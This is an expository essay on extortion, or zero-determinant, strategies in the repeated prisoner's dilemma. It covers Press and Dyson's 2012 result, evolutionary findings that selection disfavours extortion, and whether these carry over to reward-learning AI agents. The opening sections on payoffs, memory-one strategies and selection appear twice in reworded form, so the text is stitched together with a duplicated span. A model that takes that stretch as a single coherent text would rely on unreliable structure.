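# Is extortion disfavoured among learning agents? Payoff-linking strategies in repeated games, from evolution to multi-agent AI

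## The repeated game, and what it means for a strategy to be disfavoured

The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players, each of whom chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will choose. Defecting earns a player a higher payoff whatever the other does, yet both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and it has become the standard model of cases in which private and joint interests conflict. In the repeated version, the same two players meet many times and can base each choice on earlier ones, so defecting in one round may lower a player's payoffs in later rounds.

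Repetition can support cooperation, but it can also give one player leverage over the other. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that one player can tie the other's long-run payoff to its own, on terms that always leave it with the larger gain. They called this extortion. Within about a year, several groups found that evolution in large populations works against it. Those groups modelled players who follow fixed rules and occasionally copy someone more successful. An AI agent that learns from reward instead changes its rule as a result of play, so the finding may or may not hold for it.

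### A game with numbers

In the simplest prisoner's dilemma, the donation game, a player who cooperates incurs a cost to give the other player a larger benefit. Suppose the benefit is 3 and the cost is 1. If both players cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 0. If only one cooperates, the cooperator loses 1 and the defector gains 3.

| Payoffs (A, B) | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
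| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran simulations with these same values, and this game will be the running example. Whatever B does, A earns exactly 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, because defecting saves the cost and changes nothing else in that round. The pair earns the most together when both cooperate every round. If they instead took turns, one cooperating while the other defects, each would average only 1.

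### Repetition and memory

In much of the theory, the game never ends and each player's score is the average payoff per round. Alternatively, the players meet again after each round with probability δ, so the game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average and is a one-shot game when δ = 0.

Cooperation can be the better choice only if δ is large enough. Against an opponent who cooperates in the first round and then repeats the player's previous move, a constant defector earns 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards, or 3(1 − δ) per round. A constant cooperator earns 2 per round. Cooperating is therefore better when δ exceeds 1/3, the ratio of cost to benefit. Machine-learning researchers get the same arithmetic from a discount factor, which multiplies a reward by δ for each round of delay.

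A strategy for a repeated game could depend on the whole history, but most of the early work on extortion uses memory-one strategies, which look back a single round. Such a strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round: both cooperated, only the other player defected, only the player itself defected, both defected. In that order, four simple strategies are:

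- Always cooperate: (1, 1, 1, 1).
- Always defect: (0, 0, 0, 0).
- Tit-for-tat: (1, 0, 1, 0). The player copies the other's last move.
- Win-stay, lose-shift: (1, 0, 0, 1). The player cooperates exactly when both made the same move in the last round.

When two players use memory-one strategies, the strategies determine the probability of moving from any outcome in one round to any outcome in the next. Over many rounds, the share of rounds with each outcome settles at a steady value. A player's average payoff is then 2 times the share in which both players cooperate, plus 3 times the share in which only that player defects, minus the share in which only that player cooperates.

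Two tit-for-tat players who both open with cooperation earn 2 each per round, but if one opens with defection, they keep alternating between cooperating and defecting, and each averages 1. To stop the opening move from determining long-run payoffs, Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, let players carry out the wrong move with a small probability. When such mistakes are very rare, the long-run average payoffs in the running game to the player named on the left are as follows.

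| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit-for-tat | Win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 2 | −1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| **Always defect** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Win-stay, lose-shift** | 2.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 2 |

Tit-for-tat does badly against itself because one mistake sets off a long exchange of retaliation. Two win-stay, lose-shift players recover within a couple of rounds. After a mistake, both defect once, and because they have then made the same move, both return to cooperation. But if a win-stay, lose-shift player defects by mistake against an unconditional cooperator, it gets a higher payoff and keeps defecting. This is why it ends up with 2.5 and the cooperator with 0.5.

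### Extortion without threats

Extortion ordinarily means getting something by force or threats. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) distinguish this from the implicit extortion possible in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where one player ends up with an outsized share of the gains.

A threat game shows the difference. In the version in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), both sides get 0 if nobody makes a threat. If the target gives in to a threat, the target loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. So even a target who gives in is worse off than if there had been no threat, and the threatener needs some way to make the threat credible, since carrying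 it out brings only a loss.

In the technical sense, an extortioner is a player who follows, without announcing it, a rule that makes its gain over mutual defection a fixed multiple, greater than one, of the opponent's gain. An opponent who goes along with this ends up above 0 in the running game, but gains less than the extortioner.

Both senses appear in writing on AI. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey from the Cooperative AI Foundation, uses the everyday sense. One of its examples is ransomware, which works better if the hacker can credibly promise to restore the data. Evidence that evolution selects against payoff-linking strategies gives no reason to expect ransomware to die out.

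### Three ways in which behaviour changes

The first process is copying. A population of players meets in pairs, everyone collects payoffs, and then a player compares itself with a randomly chosen role model. In the rule that Nowak (2026) uses in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, the player takes over the role model's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ)),

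where Δ is the role model's payoff minus the player's own, scaled by the number of games a player can expect to play, and β is the intensity of selection. At β = 0 payoffs make no difference and the player copies half the time. With β = 1 and a role model ahead by 2, the probability is about 0.88. Occasionally a player picks a strategy at random instead, which is the model's version of mutation.

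Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, point out that an update step in such models can be read either as one individual dying and another's offspring taking its place, or as one individual dropping its strategy and imitating a teacher. Biologists can use the first reading and social scientists the second. Under both readings, the strategy stays fixed during a game. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (2023) explicitly separates the short timescale on which players use fixed strategies from the long one on which they revise them.

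In the second process, a single agent learns from its own reward. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple case. The learner changes its strategy slightly, works out what the new version would earn against the same opponent, and keeps the change only if its own payoff would rise. Researchers in multi-agent learning call such a learner naive because it treats the opponent as part of a fixed environment.

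Copying and learning can lead the same player to different strategies, because a copier compares its payoff with other players' payoffs, while a learner compares it with what it could have earned by playing differently. Suppose a win-stay, lose-shift player earns 2.5 against an unconditional cooperator, who earns 0.5. If the player copies its partner only when the partner earns more, it keeps its own strategy. If it instead tries out alternatives against that partner, it discovers that always defecting earns 3.

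A naive learner's model of its environment is also wrong whenever the opponent is learning too. Hammond and colleagues give the example of Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a running estimate of how much each action is worth. Under modest conditions, a lone Q-learner is guaranteed to find the best policy, but several Q-learners in a game of mixed interests can cycle forever.

In the third process, selection among learning rules, ways of changing one's strategy spread or die out. McAvoy and colleagues again use two timescales. In the short run, each player uses a fixed learning rule to adjust its strategy against an opponent. In the long run, players switch to learning rules that have earned high payoffs.

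AI systems go through something like the second and third processes together. Hammond and colleagues compare training by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters in small steps to improve its score, to the development of one organism. They compare the choices of developers, users and regulators about which models to keep, copy or ban to natural selection. A language model can also learn even faster, within a single conversation, by adapting to the history it is given without any change to its parameters.

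### Stable, fixed, favoured

The oldest test of evolutionary success is whether a strategy that everybody uses (the resident) can keep out a rare newcomer (the mutant). *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models* restates John Maynard Smith and George Price's two ways to pass it. Either the resident earns more against a resident than the mutant does, or the two earn the same against a resident and the resident earns more against a mutant than the mutant does.

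In the payoff table above, a resident in a population of win-stay, lose-shift players earns 2 and an invading defector earns 1.5, so the defector fails, provided the benefit is more than twice the cost. Always defect is vulnerable to tit-for-tat. A tit-for-tat mutant ties with the defectors at 0, but earns 1 against another tit-for-tat player, where a defector would get 0. Tit-for-tat in turn gives way to unconditional cooperators, who earn 2 against tit-for-tat players, while those players earn only 1 against each other. Defectors can then overrun the cooperators. Baek and colleagues find this cycle in their simulations.

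Real populations are finite, so chance affects which strategies spread. A mutant that makes no difference to anyone's payoff still has a probability of 1/N of taking over a population of N individuals by random drift. Theorists call a complete takeover fixation, and they say that selection favours a mutant whose probability of fixation is above 1/N and disfavours one whose probability is below it. For a single tit-for-tat player in a population of 100 defectors, Baek and colleagues put the probability at 0.013, compared with 0.01 for a neutral mutant. Selection therefore favours tit-for-tat, even though nearly 99 in 100 such mutants disappear. The advantage is slight because a lone tit-for-tat player earns no more than the defectors around it and needs a second one to appear by chance.

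Stability and fixation both concern a contest between a resident and a mutant. The conclusion about extortion depends mostly on a broader measure, the share of time that an evolving population spends with a strategy over a very long run of mutations. If payoffs had no effect, each of n strategies would have an average share of 1/n. Nowak and colleagues say that selection favours a strategy if its share is larger than that. A strategy with a smaller share is disfavoured.

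Memory-one strategies form a continuum, so no single one can have a share of its own. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, therefore consider regions of strategies. Each strategy's four probabilities make it a point in a four-dimensional cube of volume 1. If mutants arise evenly across the cube and payoffs have no effect, the population spends a share of its time in each region equal to that region's volume. Suppose the strategies close to extortion fill 1% of the cube. Selection favours them if the population spends 3% of its time there, and disfavours them if it spends 0.2%.

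Under the 1/n standard, selection can favour several strategies at once, even if one is far more common than the others. When Baek and colleagues let a population choose among the sixteen memory-one strategies that never randomise, each strategy's neutral share was 1/16, or 6.25%. At a low cost of cooperation, win-stay, lose-shift accounted for 26.0% of the time and always defect for 10.9%, so selection favoured both. As *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* notes, a player whom no opponent can outscore may still fail in a population, because its success there depends on its total score against everyone it meets, including its own kind.

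Whether a strategy is disfavoured also depends on the population size, mutation rate and intensity of selection. Nowak shows this for donation games with 1,000 players, strong selection and a fixed set of available strategies. When mutations occur in fewer than one update in 10,000, the population spends more time in defection than in cooperation. When the mutation rate is between 0.5% and 5%, it cooperates nearly all the time.

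### What changes when the players learn

There are reasons to doubt that a verdict reached this way carries over to learning agents. A strategy that spreads by copying meets itself increasingly often, so it has to do well against its own kind. An agent that trains against one partner does not, unless its developer releases many copies of it, which is easy with software. The comparison that drives change also differs. A naive learner changes its policy only according to whether another would give it a higher payoff, even if its opponent's payoff is several times its own.

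The last reason, which seems to me the deepest, concerns when strategies change. In the population models, a strategy's payoff depends on the two strategies in play, and neither changes until the game is over. If the opponent revises its policy during play, a player's actions now affect the policy the opponent will have a hundred rounds later, and the player can choose its actions to influence that policy.

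## The repeated game, and what it means for a strategy to be disfavoured

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and it has become the standard model of conflict between private and joint interests. In the repeated version, the same two players meet many times and can base each choice on earlier ones, so a player who defects in one round may be punished in a later one.

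Repetition can support cooperation, but it also gives a player other kinds of leverage. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that one player can tie the other's long-run payoff to its own so that the first player always gains more. They called this extortion. Within about a year, several groups had found that evolution in large populations works against it. They modelled players who follow fixed rules and occasionally copy someone more successful. An AI agent that learns from reward changes its rule as a result of play, so the finding may or may not hold for it.

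### A game with numbers

In the simplest prisoner's dilemma, the donation game, a player cooperates by paying a cost to give the other player a larger benefit. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, two cooperators each gain 2, and two defectors get nothing. If only one player cooperates, the cooperator loses 1 and the defector gains 3.

| Payoffs (A, B) | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
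| A defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran simulations with these same values, and this game is the running example from here on. Whatever B does, A gains 1 in that round by defecting, because defecting saves A the cost of cooperating and changes nothing else. The pair earns the most together when both cooperate every round. If they instead took turns, one cooperating while the other defects, each would average only 1 per round.

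### Repetition and memory

In much of the theory, the game never ends and each player's score is the average payoff per round. The alternative is that the players meet again after each round with probability δ, so a game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. When δ is zero, this is the one-shot game.

Whether cooperation can earn more than defection depends on δ. Against an opponent who cooperates in the first round and then repeats the player's last move, a constant defector earns 3 once and nothing later, which comes to 3(1 − δ) per round. A constant cooperator earns 2 per round. Cooperating is therefore better once δ exceeds 1/3, which is also the ratio of cost to benefit. Machine-learning researchers get the same arithmetic by using δ as a discount factor, multiplying a reward by δ for each round it lies in the future.

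A strategy for a repeated game could depend on the whole history, but most of the early work on extortion uses memory-one strategies, which look back a single round. Such a strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round: both cooperated, only the other player defected, only the player itself defected, both defected. In that order, four simple strategies are:

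- Always cooperate: (1, 1, 1, 1).
- Always defect: (0, 0, 0, 0).
- Tit-for-tat: (1, 0, 1, 0). The player copies the other's last move.
- Win-stay, lose-shift: (1, 0, 0, 1). The player cooperates exactly when both made the same move in the last round.

Two memory-one strategies together determine the probability of each outcome in the next round, given the outcome of the current one. Over many rounds, each outcome settles at a steady share of rounds. A player's average payoff is then 2 times the share of rounds in which both players cooperate, plus 3 times the share in which it alone defects, minus the share in which it alone cooperates.

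The payoff between two tit-for-tat players depends on their opening moves. If both open with cooperation, each earns 2 every round, but if one opens with defection, they take turns defecting and each averages 1. To remove this dependence, Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, let players carry out the wrong move with a small probability. When such mistakes are very rare in the running game, the long-run average payoffs to the player named on the left are as follows.

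| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit-for-tat | Win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2 | −1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Always defect | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 2 |

Tit-for-tat does badly against itself because one slip sets off a long exchange of retaliation. Two win-stay, lose-shift players recover within a couple of rounds. After a slip, both defect once, and because their moves then match, both return to cooperation. But if a win-stay, lose-shift player defects by mistake against an unconditional cooperator, it earns a higher payoff and keeps defecting, so it ends up with 2.5 and the cooperator with 0.5.

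### Extortion without threats

In ordinary speech, extortion means getting something by force or threats. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) distinguish this from implicit extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where one player ends up with an outsized share of the gains.

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) illustrates the difference with a threat game in which both sides get 0 if nobody makes a threat. If the target gives in to a threat, the target loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. The target is therefore worse off than if no threat had been made, even after giving in. The threatener needs some way to make the threat credible, since carrying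 it out only brings a loss.

An extortioner, in the technical sense, follows a rule that makes its gain over mutual defection a fixed multiple, greater than one, of the opponent's gain, without announcing anything. An opponent who goes along with this shares the surplus, ending up above 0 in the running game but gaining less than the extortioner.

Both senses of "extortion" appear in writing on AI. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey from the Cooperative AI Foundation, uses the everyday sense. One of its examples is ransomware, which works better if the hacker can credibly promise to restore the data. Evidence that evolution selects against payoff-linking strategies is not evidence that ransomware will die out.

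### Copying, learning, and selection among learners

In the population models, behaviour changes by copying. Players meet in pairs, everyone collects payoffs, and then a player compares itself with a random role model. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, uses a rule under which the player takes over the role model's strategy with probability

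1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ)),

where Δ is the role model's payoff minus the player's own, scaled by the number of games a player can expect to play, and β is the intensity of selection. At β = 0 payoffs make no difference and the player copies half the time. With β = 1 and Δ = 2, the probability is about 0.88. Occasionally a player picks a strategy at random instead, which is the model's version of mutation.

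Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, point out that a single update step in such models can mean either that one individual dies and another's offspring takes its place, or that one individual drops its strategy and imitates a teacher. Biologists can use the first reading, and social scientists the second. Under both readings, an individual's strategy stays fixed during a game. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (2023) explicitly separates the short timescale on which players use fixed strategies from the long one on which they revise them.

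A single agent can also learn from its own reward, without a population to copy from. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple case. The learner slightly changes its strategy, works out what the new version would earn against the same opponent, and keeps the change only if its payoff rises. Researchers in multi-agent learning call this kind of learner naive because it treats the opponent as part of a fixed environment.

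Copying and learning can lead the same player in different directions, because a copier compares its payoff with other players' payoffs, while a learner compares it with what it could earn by playing differently. For example, a win-stay, lose-shift player facing an unconditional cooperator earns 2.5, while its partner earns 0.5. If the player would copy its partner only if the partner earned more, it keeps its own strategy. If it instead tries out alternatives against that partner, it discovers that always defecting earns 3.

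A naive learner's model of the world is wrong whenever its opponent is also learning. Hammond and colleagues give the example of Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a running estimate of each action's value. A lone Q-learner is guaranteed to reach the best policy under modest conditions, but several Q-learners in a game of mixed interests can cycle indefinitely.

Finally, selection can act on the learning rules themselves, so that ways of changing strategy spread or die out. McAvoy and colleagues model this with two timescales. In the short run, each player uses a fixed learning rule to adjust its strategy against an opponent. In the long run, players switch to learning rules that have earned high payoffs.

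AI systems go through something like both learning and selection. Hammond and colleagues compare training by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters in small steps to improve its score, to the development of one organism. They compare the choices of developers, users and regulators about which models to keep, copy or ban to natural selection. A language model can also learn within a single conversation by adapting to the history it has been given, which is faster than training and doesn't change its parameters.

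### Stable, fixed, favoured

The oldest test of evolutionary success is whether a strategy used by everybody, the residents, can keep out a rare mutant strategy. John Maynard Smith and George Price gave two ways to pass, which *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models* restates. Either a resident earns more against a resident than a mutant does, or the two earn the same against a resident and a resident earns more against a mutant than another mutant does.

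In the payoff table above, a resident in a population of win-stay, lose-shift players earns 2 and an invading defector earns 1.5, so the defector fails. This requires the benefit to be more than twice the cost. A population that always defects is vulnerable to tit-for-tat, which ties with the residents at 0 but earns 1 against its own kind, where a defector would get 0. Tit-for-tat gives way to unconditional cooperators, who earn 2 against it while its users earn 1 against each other. Defectors can then overrun the cooperators. Baek and colleagues also find this cycle.

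Real populations are finite, so chance affects which strategies spread. A mutant that makes no difference to anyone's payoff will take over a population of N individuals with probability 1/N, by drift alone. Theorists call a complete takeover fixation and use 1/N as the benchmark. Selection favours a mutant whose chance of fixation is higher and disfavours one whose chance is lower. In a population of 100 defectors, Baek and colleagues put the chance for a single tit-for-tat player at 0.013, against a benchmark of 0.01, so selection favours it even though nearly 99 in 100 such mutants disappear. The advantage is slight because a lone tit-for-tat player earns no more than the defectors around it and needs a second one to appear by chance.

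Stability and fixation both concern a contest between a resident and a mutant. The verdict on extortion rests largely on a broader measure, the share of time that an evolving population spends with a strategy over a very long run of mutations. If payoffs had no effect, each of n strategies would have an average share of 1/n. Nowak and colleagues say that selection favours a strategy if its share is larger than 1/n; a strategy with a smaller share is disfavoured.

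Memory-one strategies form a continuum, so a population's time can't be divided among individual strategies. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) instead measures the share of time a population spends in a region of strategies. Each memory-one strategy is defined by four probabilities, which makes it a point in a four-dimensional cube of volume 1. If mutants arise evenly across the cube and payoffs have no effect, the share of time the population spends in a region equals the region's volume. If the strategies close to extortion filled 1% of the cube, for example, selection would disfavour them if the population spent less than 1% of its time there and favour them if it spent more.

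Selection favours a strategy under the 1/n standard if its share exceeds the neutral share, so two favoured strategies can differ widely in how common they are. Baek and colleagues modelled evolution among the sixteen memory-one strategies that never randomise, for which the neutral share is 1/16, or 6.25%. At a low cost of cooperation, win-stay, lose-shift had a share of 26.0% and always defect had 10.9%, so selection favoured both. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* notes that a strategy may fail in a population, where everyone plays everyone else, even if no opponent can outscore it in a separate match.

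Whether a strategy is disfavoured also depends on the population size, mutation rate and intensity of selection in the process being studied. Nowak shows that in donation games with 1,000 players and strong selection, the population spends more time defecting than cooperating when mutations occur in fewer than one in 10,000 updates, but cooperates nearly all the time when they occur in 0.5% to 5% of updates.

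### When the players learn

Conclusions about strategies that spread by copying may not hold for agents that change their policies during play. A strategy that spreads by copying meets itself more and more often, so it has to do well against itself. An agent that trains against one partner does not need to, unless its developer releases many copies of it, which is easy with software. The comparison that drives the change also differs, because a naive learner compares only its own payoffs under different policies, even when its opponent's payoff is several times higher.

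The largest difference is probably when strategies change. In the population models, a payoff depends on two strategies that stay fixed until the game is over. With adaptive agents, as Hammond and colleagues put it, the strategies become variables, which change according to each agent's learning algorithm and settings such as its learning rate. A player's current actions then affect its opponent's strategy a hundred rounds later, and the player can choose those actions with that effect in mind.

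Hammond and colleagues call on theorists to work out which ideas from evolutionary game theory apply to AI systems and which need adapting first. "Disfavoured" needs adapting because its benchmark is what a population would do if payoffs had no effect, and a network that trains on reward has no obvious counterpart to that. One could count how often training from random starting points ends in extortion, or ask whether an extorting learner earns more than some other learner would in its place, but the two measures might well give different results.

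## 2012: one player can tie its payoff to its opponent's

In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) proved that a player who remembers only the last round can enforce a payoff link, a straight-line relation between the two players' long-run payoffs that holds whatever the other player does. Few people had expected a new basic fact about the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which was already among the most studied games.

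Press came across these strategies by accident. In an online discussion of the result, *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (Press and Dyson, 2012), Press recalled that his computer search for stable strategies kept crashing. The crash points all lay on one plane in the space of strategies. The program worked only if a player's strategy affected that player's own score, and on this plane it doesn't. Dyson worked out the general equations within a day of seeing the problem.

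### An extortioner in the running game

Suppose that player A cooperates with probability 0.6 after B has cooperated, and never otherwise. Written as a memory-one strategy, this is (0.6, 0, 0.6, 0). If B cooperates in a share y of all rounds, A cooperates in a share 0.6y. Every time B cooperates, A gains 3 and B pays 1, and the reverse holds when A cooperates. The long-run payoffs are therefore

A: 3y − 0.6y = 2.4y

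B: 3(0.6y) − y = 0.8y.

A earns three times as much as B for every possible y, so the extortion factor χ is 3. B can only change how far along the line their payoffs fall. If B always defects, both get 0. If B always cooperates, A earns 2.4 and B earns 0.8, whereas mutual cooperation would earn them 2 each. B's payoff rises with y, so always cooperating is B's best response to this opponent.

B can't escape by changing when it cooperates, because both payoffs depend only on the total share y. A's rule amounts to playing tit-for-tat with probability 0.6 in each round and defecting otherwise.

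### Why the link holds

The shortcut above relies on the simple payoffs of the donation game, but Press and Dyson's theorem covers any repeated game with two players and two actions. Press and Dyson wrote a weighted sum of the two payoffs as a determinant, a number computed from a square table of numbers. One column of the table depends only on A's strategy. If A chooses its four probabilities so that this column matches the one containing the payoffs, the determinant is zero, and so is the weighted sum. Strategies that do this are therefore called "zero-determinant strategies".

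Hilbe and colleagues give a more elementary proof in an appendix that shows more clearly what A is doing. It tracks how A's probability of cooperating changes from one round to the next. If both players cooperate in a round, A's probability is 1 for that round, because A did cooperate, and 0.6 for the next, a change of −0.4. The table compares this change with A's payoff minus three times B's payoff in the same round.

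| This round | Change in A's probability of cooperating | A's payoff − 3 × B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Only A cooperates | 0 − 1 = −1 | −1 − 9 = −10 |
| Only B cooperates | 0.6 − 0 = 0.6 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| Both defect | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

In every row, the change is exactly one tenth of the payoff expression. Let x(n) be the probability that A cooperates in round n, and let A(n) and B(n) be the expected payoffs in that round. Then

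x(n + 1) − x(n) = 0.1 × [A(n) − 3B(n)].

When we add these equations for rounds 1 to N, the terms x(2) to x(N) each appear on the left once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave x(N + 1) − x(1). This is a difference between two probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1. Dividing by N shows that the average of A(n) − 3B(n) is within 10/N of zero. After 1,000 rounds it is within 0.01 of zero, and in the infinite game it is zero.

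The argument does not depend on B's strategy. The payoffs stay on the line even if B remembers the entire history or switches strategies on every move. Press and Dyson prove each point in a separate appendix. They also show that for any opponent with a longer memory than A's, there is one who remembers only as much as A does and against whom A gets the same score.

In general, A can enforce the link αA + βB + γ = 0, where A and B stand for the players' long-run payoffs. To do so, the change in its probability of cooperating after each of the four outcomes must equal α times its own payoff plus β times B's payoff plus γ. The only other requirement is that A's four probabilities of cooperating lie between 0 and 1. In the example, α is 0.1, β is −0.3 and γ is 0. Many strategies can enforce the same link. For instance, halving α and β gives the strategy (0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0), which enforces the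 link in the example but corrects each imbalance half as fast.

For the donation game, Hilbe and colleagues reduce the condition to requiring that the first and last probabilities add up to the same total as the middle two. Tit-for-tat, (1, 0, 1, 0), meets this condition, but win-stay, lose-shift, (1, 0, 0, 1), doesn't, because its totals are 2 and 0. The strategies that meet it form a three-dimensional slice of the four-dimensional cube, so a strategy drawn at random has no chance of being one of them. An agent that ends up with an exact payoff link has therefore had help or been under some pressure towards one.

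### Equalizers, extortioners and generous strategies

An equalizer fixes its opponent's payoff at a constant. In the running game, A can do this by making its probability of cooperating higher by exactly 1/3 after B cooperates than after B defects. For example, if those probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3 and B cooperates in a share y of rounds, A cooperates in a share 1/3 + y/3, and B earns 3(1/3 + y/3) − y = 1 for any y. A can hold B's payoff at any value from 0, the payoff for mutual defection, to 2, the payoff for mutual cooperation. Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak pointed out in the online discussion that they had known of equalizers before 2012, though the wider family of links was new to them.

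A player can't fix its own payoff this way. Press and Dyson found that the only strategy satisfying the equations is (1, 1, 0, 0), under which the player repeats its first move forever.

An extortioner's link passes through the mutual-defection payoff with χ above 1. The extortioner's fourth probability is always 0, so it never cooperates after mutual defection. In the running game, if A is an extortioner and B always cooperates, A earns 8χ/(1 + 3χ) and B earns 8/(1 + 3χ). Raising χ from 3 to 10 increases A's best payoff only from 2.40 to 2.58, while B's falls from 0.80 to 0.26. No value of χ gives A more than 2.67. A very high χ also leaves B with almost no reason to cooperate, which Press and Dyson see as the natural limit on A's greed.

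Now change A's two probabilities from 0.6 and 0 to 1 and 0.4. A cooperates in a share 0.4 + 0.6y of rounds, and the payoffs become

A: 2.4y − 0.4

B: 0.8y + 1.2.

If B always cooperates, both earn 2. If B cooperates less often, A's payoff falls below 2 by three times as much as B's does. The link still has a slope of 3 but now passes through the mutual-cooperation payoff, which makes the strategy generous. Hilbe and colleagues call such strategies compliant and credit Stewart and Plotkin with drawing attention to them.

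| A's probability of cooperating after B cooperates / defects | Payoffs (A, B) if B always cooperates | Payoffs (A, B) if B always defects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 / 0 (extortioner, χ = 3) | 2.4, 0.8 | 0, 0 |
| 1 / 0.4 (generous, same slope) | 2, 2 | −0.4, 1.2 |
| 2/3 / 1/3 (equalizer) | 2.33, 1 | −0.33, 1 |
| 1 / 0 (tit-for-tat) | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

A player can therefore enforce a payoff link without extorting. In the first two rows, B has the same incentive to cooperate, since its payoff rises by 0.8 as it goes from never cooperating to always cooperating. The two strategies differ in where the line sits, and therefore in which player earns less. An extortioner never earns less than its opponent as long as the opponent earns at least 0. A generous player never earns more than its opponent, because both would have to earn more than 2, which can't happen in this game. So evidence that agents can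 learn to enforce payoff links doesn't yet show that they can learn, or will choose, to extort.

### Opponents who adapt and opponents who reason

The "evolutionary" opponent in Press and Dyson's title would now be called a naive learner. They claimed that such an opponent ends up giving the extortioner what it wants.

They began with B's first step. If B starts out always defecting, both players earn 0. Only the last of B's four probabilities matters at this point, because mutual defection is the only outcome that occurs. In the running game with χ = 3, raising this probability from 0 to 0.01 increases B's payoff by about 0.008, so B benefits from a small step towards cooperation. But in prisoner's dilemmas where taking turns defecting gives players a lower average payoff than mutual defection, the first step lowers B's payoff.

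Press and Dyson tested where further steps lead, using payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator. A kept to a fixed extortion strategy with factor 5, while B made small changes that each raised its own score. Press and Dyson plotted ten runs that differed in how easily B could alter each of its four probabilities, and they tried many more. In every run, B ended up at the point where A earns its maximum of 3.94 and B earns 1.59. They had no proof that B can always reach this point through such changes. From 2013, other researchers examined much more closely how adapting opponents respond to a fixed extortioner.

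B's decision changes if B has a theory of mind, which here means that B sees A as a player who might change strategy in response to B's actions. B then faces something like an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. In the running example, accepting gives A 2.4 and B 0.8, while refusing by always defecting gives both 0. Refusal hurts A more than B, and B may hope that A will eventually settle for a lower factor. But if A has fixed its strategy and "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it, B's refusal achieves nothing.

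When both players know about payoff links, they have a more cooperative option. Each can use an equalizer to set the other's payoff to 2. In the running game, this means always cooperating after the other has cooperated and cooperating with probability 2/3 after the other has defected. If A defects, A still earns 2, because B's strategy fixes A's payoff. Press described this as an enforceable treaty, in which a violator gains nothing and the other player can lower the violator's score for as long as the violation lasted.

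Sigmund and Nowak had one objection, which they called semantic but which matters a good deal. They wrote that populations evolve, while the "evolutionary" players in Press and Dyson's paper only adapt. Press and Dyson made a claim about one fixed extortioner facing one learner, and said little about whether extortion would spread through a population. Sigmund and Nowak doubted that it would, because two players who each insist on doing twice as well as the other both get nothing. The simulations of 2012 and 2013 confirmed their doubts.

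### Short games and mistakes

The results so far assume an endless game without errors. AI agents mostly interact for a limited time, so it matters how well these results hold in finite games.

Suppose the game continues after each round with probability δ. A can respond to B's cooperation only in the next round, which may never come. To keep the extortion factor at 3, A must therefore defect in the first round and then, whenever B has just cooperated, cooperate with probability 0.6/δ instead of 0.6. A probability can't exceed 1, so this works only if δ is at least 0.6, which means the game lasts at least 2.5 rounds on average.

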